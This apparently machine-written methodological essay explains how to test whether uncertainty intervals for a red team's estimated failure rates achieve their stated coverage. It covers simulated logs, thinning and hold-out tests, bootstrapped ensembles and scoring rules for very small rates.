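A red team usually has one log and does not know the true failure rate, so it cannot tell from that log whether its intervals have 95% coverage. To test the procedure, an analyst has to run it many times on data where the rate is known or well measured, and count how often the interval contains that rate. The analyst can simulate logs from invented failure rates, hide most of the attempts in a heavily tested region, or hide an entire region.

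### Why good average coverage is not enough

Suppose a procedure gives intervals for 20 regions. In the 19 well-tested regions, the interval always contains the true rate, and in the one thinly tested region it never does. The average coverage is 95%, yet the procedure fails in the region where the analyst most needs it.

Averaging over true rates can hide the same kind of problem. Bowyer and colleagues found 92.5% coverage for normal intervals from 100 questions, but that figure is an average over true rates from 0 to 100%. At a true rate of 1%, the binomial distribution gives coverage of only about 63%, because 37% of 100-question logs contain no failures and produce an interval of zero width.

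Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, recommend measuring coverage separately at each input x, over many simulated datasets:

coverage at x = share of simulated datasets whose interval at x contains the true value at x.

This is pointwise coverage. For a region, the same definition applies with the region's failure rate in place of the value at x.

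Counting the inputs covered within one dataset is no substitute, because errors at different inputs are related. Suppose the true function is a straight line through the origin, and a method gives an interval for its unknown slope that contains the true slope in exactly 95% of datasets. If the interval from one dataset contains the true slope, the method covers the whole line. Otherwise it covers only the origin. Leaving out the origin, the share of inputs covered in any one dataset is therefore either 100% or 0%, and one cannot tell from either figure that the method has the correct coverage.

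In one experiment, Sluijterman and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a known curve. They computed 80% intervals with a bootstrapped ensemble of 50 networks and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network. Intervals for the next noisy observation had close to 80% coverage in every simulation. At some inputs, intervals for the curve itself contained the true value in every simulation, but at others they hardly ever did.

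They also built a simulation from data on Boston house prices. The bootstrap's coverage at individual inputs was typically 38 percentage points away from the 80% target. Dropout's was typically 20 points away, though its intervals were more than twice as wide. When the training data had a sparse stretch in the middle, the bootstrap did better. Its intervals widened there, as they should, while dropout's narrowed. The usual check on a single test set had favoured dropout.

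*Deep Bootstrap* (2026) still reports average coverage, the share of test inputs whose intervals contain the true value for one fitted model. This average does not show for which inputs the intervals miss the true value.

### Simulating a log from known failure rates

In a simulation test, the analyst invents the truth and checks whether the procedure recovers it.

1. Keep the inputs of the real log and assign each a true failure probability. Sluijterman and colleagues suggest fitting a random forest to the real data and treating its predictions as the truth.
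2. Calculate each region's true rate by averaging these probabilities over the region's target distribution.
3. Draw a new verdict for every attempt. An input with a probability of 2% becomes a failure 2% of the time. If the interval should also allow for a different choice of inputs, redraw those too.
4. Run the whole procedure on the simulated log, including any tuning, and record the interval for each region.
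5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and calculate the coverage for each region separately.

A forest fitted to the invented log would give region C a true rate near zero, so almost any interval that starts at zero would contain it. The analyst should therefore try several true rates in each thinly tested region. For example, an interval for B that pools its attempts with A's has close to 95% coverage if B's true rate is 2% but almost none if it is 8%, so simulating only the 2% rate would miss the problem.

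The test has sampling noise of its own. With 100 independent repetitions and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 2.2 percentage points.

If 95 of the 100 intervals contain the true rate, the exact interval for the coverage runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. Huang and colleagues published such intervals for their own coverage results. A thousand repetitions reduce the standard error to 0.7 points, but each one requires a complete ensemble. *Parton distribution functions* (2020), a review from particle physics, says such tests take considerable computation. In its example, 100 ensembles with 100 members each require 10,000 fits. Percentile limits need 1,000 members per ensemble, so 100 repetitions take 100,000 fits.

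A simulation can reveal only faults that arise under the conditions the analyst chose. If the analyst draws the failure probabilities from a smooth model, an estimator that assumes smoothness will do well. If the simulated judge never errs, the test leaves out judge error. Region D has no data, so the analyst has to make up its failure rate, and the result mostly reflects how well the estimator's assumptions match the analyst's.

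### Thinning a heavily tested region

A thinning test uses real verdicts. The analyst keeps only a few of the verdicts from a well-tested region, computes intervals from them, and compares those intervals with the failure rate in the full data.

1. Take region A, where 2,000 attempts produced 40 failures, and use its observed rate of 2.0% as the reference.
2. Choose 40 of A's attempts at random and hide the other 1,960. If attempts come in families, choose whole families.
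3. Run the procedure on the reduced log. Average the predictions over the inputs of all 2,000 attempts, so that the interval and the reference refer to the same inputs.
4. Check whether the interval contains 2.0%.
5. Repeat with a new random selection.

For methods that only count failures, the analyst can calculate how often the interval contains the true rate from the probability of drawing each number of failures. About 44% of the selections contain no failures. The ordinary bootstrap interval contains the true rate of 2.0% in 55% of selections, Wilson's in 96% and the exact interval in 99%. This calculation isn't available for a trained ensemble, so the analyst has to refit it for each selection.

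*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of replay for a coding benchmark. It draws random selections from recorded results and compares the resulting intervals with the score on the full set. It defines coverage over random selections from one fixed set of outcomes, so the test measures how often the intervals contain the recorded score. A new set of outcomes could give a different score.

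The difference matters little for wide intervals, because A's observed rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a rate based on 40 attempts. But a pooled ensemble interval might run only from 1.4% to 2.6%, about as wide as the exact interval for the reference. It could contain the observed 2.0% every time and still miss a true rate of 2.7%.

Repeated thinnings also share data. The 2,000 attempts contain only 50 separate sets of 40, so 100 random selections must overlap, and each of A's 40 failures appears in about two of them. The standard error of 2.2 points still applies to coverage of the recorded 2.0%, but it does not measure how much the result would change with a fresh log of 2,000 attempts, and extra thinnings cannot reduce that uncertainty. The selections should also be small. If each contained 1,000 attempts, it would include half of the reference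 data, and the coverage would look too good.

Another problem with thinning A in the invented log is that it leaves only 120 attempts in total and about two failures, so the ensemble has almost nothing to borrow from. Region B, by contrast, has 2,000 attempts next to it. A fairer test would divide A by one of its features, thin one part and leave the other intact.

Even then, A may not represent rarely tested regions well. Attackers tend to return to regions where they have found failures, so a heavily tested region may have a higher failure rate or more repetitive prompts. Thinning A measures coverage only at a failure rate of about 2%, and coverage could differ in a region with a rate of 0.1% or 7%.

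### Leaving a whole region out

Thinning always leaves some attempts in the region. To imitate region D, the analyst has to remove them all.

1. Choose a tested region with enough attempts to measure its rate well, and remove it from the log before choosing features, the prior scale or any other setting.
2. Fit the ensemble to the remaining regions and predict an interval for the hidden one, averaging over the inputs of its hidden attempts.
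3. Compare the interval with the hidden region's measured rate, allowing for that rate's own uncertainty.
4. Repeat for other regions.

Particle physicists have used a similar test on ensembles of neural networks that estimate how a proton's momentum is divided among its constituents. In *Future tests of parton distributions*, Cruz-Martinez, Forte and Nocera (2021) fit the current method to older data and compare its predictions with later measurements, which they call a future test. They explain that simulated truth does not work outside the range of the data because a method tuned on existing measurements may have absorbed unnoticed constraints. An invented truth for an unmeasured range might break those constraints or impose false ones, and the analyst could not tell which. *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021) also uses simulated truth inside the range of the data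 and future tests outside it.

In the largest test, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues fitted the ensemble to 2,070 measurements that preceded HERA, a collider in Hamburg, and predicted 2,421 later ones. They measured the misfit as the average squared error relative to the stated uncertainty, adjusted for correlations, so a value near 1 means the errors are about as large as expected. The misfit was 23.1 with only the experimental uncertainty included, and it fell to between 1.2 and 1.4 when they added the ensemble's spread. The spread had therefore grown by about the right amount outside the range of the earlier data.

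This is encouraging evidence for ensembles, but it comes from smooth physical functions, and individual predictions can be badly wrong even when the average misfit is near 1. The researchers describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for reliable extrapolation. They had also tuned the method on the full dataset, including the later measurements. A red team that picks its prior scale after seeing every region's results has the same problem, so step 1 removes the region first.

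Each hidden region provides only one result. The invented log has three tested regions, and a procedure with 50% coverage would pass all three trials one time in eight if the trials were independent. Only A's rate is precise enough for a strict check, and removing A leaves 80 attempts and one failure for training. Even with 20 well-measured regions and no misses, the formula for a clean log gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the miss rate. That limit assumes the regions were drawn at random from the kind of region the claim is about. If D is further from the tested attacks than any hidden region was from its neighbours, success on the hidden regions may not carry over to D.

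The most direct check is to write down the interval for D and then use part of the measuring budget to test D. The new attempts give D an exact interval of its own, but comparing the earlier interval with the new results is still useful as evidence about the next untested region.

### How bootstrapped ensembles have done

An early benchmark, *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression* (Schmähling, Martin and Elster, 2021), measured coverage input by input. It generated data from known formulas, trained several kinds of network on inputs between −4 and 4, and tested them over a wider range. It compared them with a statistical model that was given the form of the formula and so had 95% coverage everywhere. The bootstrapped ensemble had 120 members, and its interval was the average of their predictions plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of those predictions.

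Inside the training range, the ensemble's coverage was near 95% and sometimes almost 100%. Coverage can exceed 95% because the members' spread can overstate the uncertainty of their average. Outside the range, results varied by problem. On sums of waves, the ensembles' uncertainty grew with the error at the outside point tested, and they outperformed the dropout methods there. On two kinds of polynomial, the bootstrapped ensemble's coverage outside the range was well below 95%. The coverage figures come from 30 to 50 retrainings, so their standard errors at 95% coverage are three to four percentage points, too small to explain a large shortfall. Later tests of Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles also found low coverage where the networks shared a large bias.

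Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, obtained better coverage with a two-stage method that uses the ensemble differently. It estimates how much more likely an observation is under one process than under another, for example how much more likely a particular spray of particles is if a quark produced it than if a gluon did.

1. Train M networks f₁, …, f_M, each on a bootstrap resample of the training data.
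2. Freeze the networks and use separate data to fit weights in the formula log ratio = w₀ + w₁f₁(x) + … + w_M f_M(x). Calculate the interval from the uncertainty in the weights.

The formula uses the members as building blocks for the interval and does not directly use the disagreement among them. It is valid only if some weighted combination of the members closely matches the true ratio.

Benevedes and Thaler tested coverage by training the ensemble 10 times on an artificial problem with a known answer. After each training they ran 300 trials, each with new data for fitting the weights. Intervals from small ensembles contained the true value too rarely, but with 16 networks the coverage was close to the stated level. Although they aim for correct coverage at each fixed x, each trial drew a new x at random, so the published curves show only average coverage. Coverage could be poor in a thinly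 sampled range of x without this being visible in the curves.

In a test on simulated particle data, where the task was to estimate the share of quarks in a mixture, intervals from 32 bootstrapped networks with fitted weights again came close to the stated coverage. An ensemble with equal weights did much worse, but that is weak evidence about ensemble spread, because the equal-weight intervals left out all uncertainty about the ratio. The method would also be hard to apply to region D, which has no verdicts for fitting the weights. The rest of the invented log has only 41 failures, compared with 25,000 events in each artificial dataset.

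### Scoring estimates of very small rates

Many methods for rare failures produce a single estimate without an interval, so the analyst needs to score how far that estimate is from the true rate. Squared error, the usual score, is misleading when rates are small. If a region's true rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 0% has a squared error of 0.01 squared percentage points, and an estimate of 1% has 0.81. An estimate of no risk therefore scores 81 times better than one that is ten times too high. When the analyst averages squared error over many events, the most common events also dominate the score.

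Comparing the logarithms of the estimated and true rates makes a tenfold error count equally at every rate, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes the average error infinite. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu point out that an earlier benchmark avoided infinite scores by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates. This adjustment would be impossible in deployment, where the true probabilities are unknown.

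For a true probability q and an estimate p, they propose the score

q^(α−2) × ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where lower is better. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when p is zero, and the factor in front makes the same relative error count about equally at different rates. The integral alone is a proper score, meaning that someone who is unsure of q gets the best expected result by reporting the average of the values they consider possible. The factor in front depends on q, so it changes the best report unless α is 2. If α is 1.5 and q is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 100,000, the best report is one in 10 million, about 50 times lower than the average. For any given q, however, the full score is still lowest when p equals q.

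The analyst uses α to set how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates. If we ignore ε, a tenfold error in either direction scores 2.96 when α is 1.5, while a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7 when α is 2. The choice of ε also matters if a method returns zeros. With α at 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu use, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 360 times the penalty for a tenfold error if the event has a probability of one in a million, but only about 10 times if the probability is one in a billion.

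Parulekar and Liu applied the score to the probability that a small language model, given random input, would pick a specific next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Two methods that searched through inputs often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero. A third method, QLD, recombined parts of the model's internal activations and tended to overestimate. Their method, GA-AMLS, moved through the activations in small steps towards the rare event. It had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

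With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS had the best score on two of the three models and roughly tied with QLD on the third. With α at 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS because the score penalized overestimates lightly compared with underestimates. A red team that considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm could therefore reasonably prefer QLD, even though it is more biased, but the team should choose α before comparing the scores.

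Even this benchmark has uncertain reference values. They come from 4.3 billion random inputs, and an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in such a sample. The relative standard error of its estimated probability is 48%, so part of the score for the rarest events reflects noise in the reference values.

### What to report so that others can repeat the test

A coverage figure means little without the design of the test behind it. Someone repeating the test needs the following details.

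1. **The reference rate.** Say whether it was invented or measured. Give the formula or fitted model for an invented rate, and the attempts, failures and exact interval for a measured one.
2. **The repetitions.** Give their number, what changed each time (verdicts, inputs, attack families, random seeds), and whether they shared data.
3. **The procedure.** List the features, model class, number of members, prior scale and judge, and say which settings the analyst chose before seeing the hidden results. Publish the code and the lists of hidden attempts.
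4. **Coverage for each region and each true rate tried.** Attach an exact interval to every coverage figure that comes from a limited number of independent repetitions.
5. **Width and direction of misses.** Give the average width, and say how often the interval lay wholly below the true rate, which is the more dangerous error, and how often wholly above it.
6. **Logs without failures.** Give their share of the repetitions, and the coverage among them.
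7. **Joint coverage.** Give the share of repetitions in which the intervals for all regions were right at once. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a study of language-model comparisons, records this for three model updates, along with width, direction of misses and the frequency of all-zero samples. Three independent intervals with 95% coverage are all correct only 86% of the time.
8. **The scoring rule for single estimates.** State α, ε and any extra weight on the rarest events, and show whether the ranking of methods changes under another reasonable choice.
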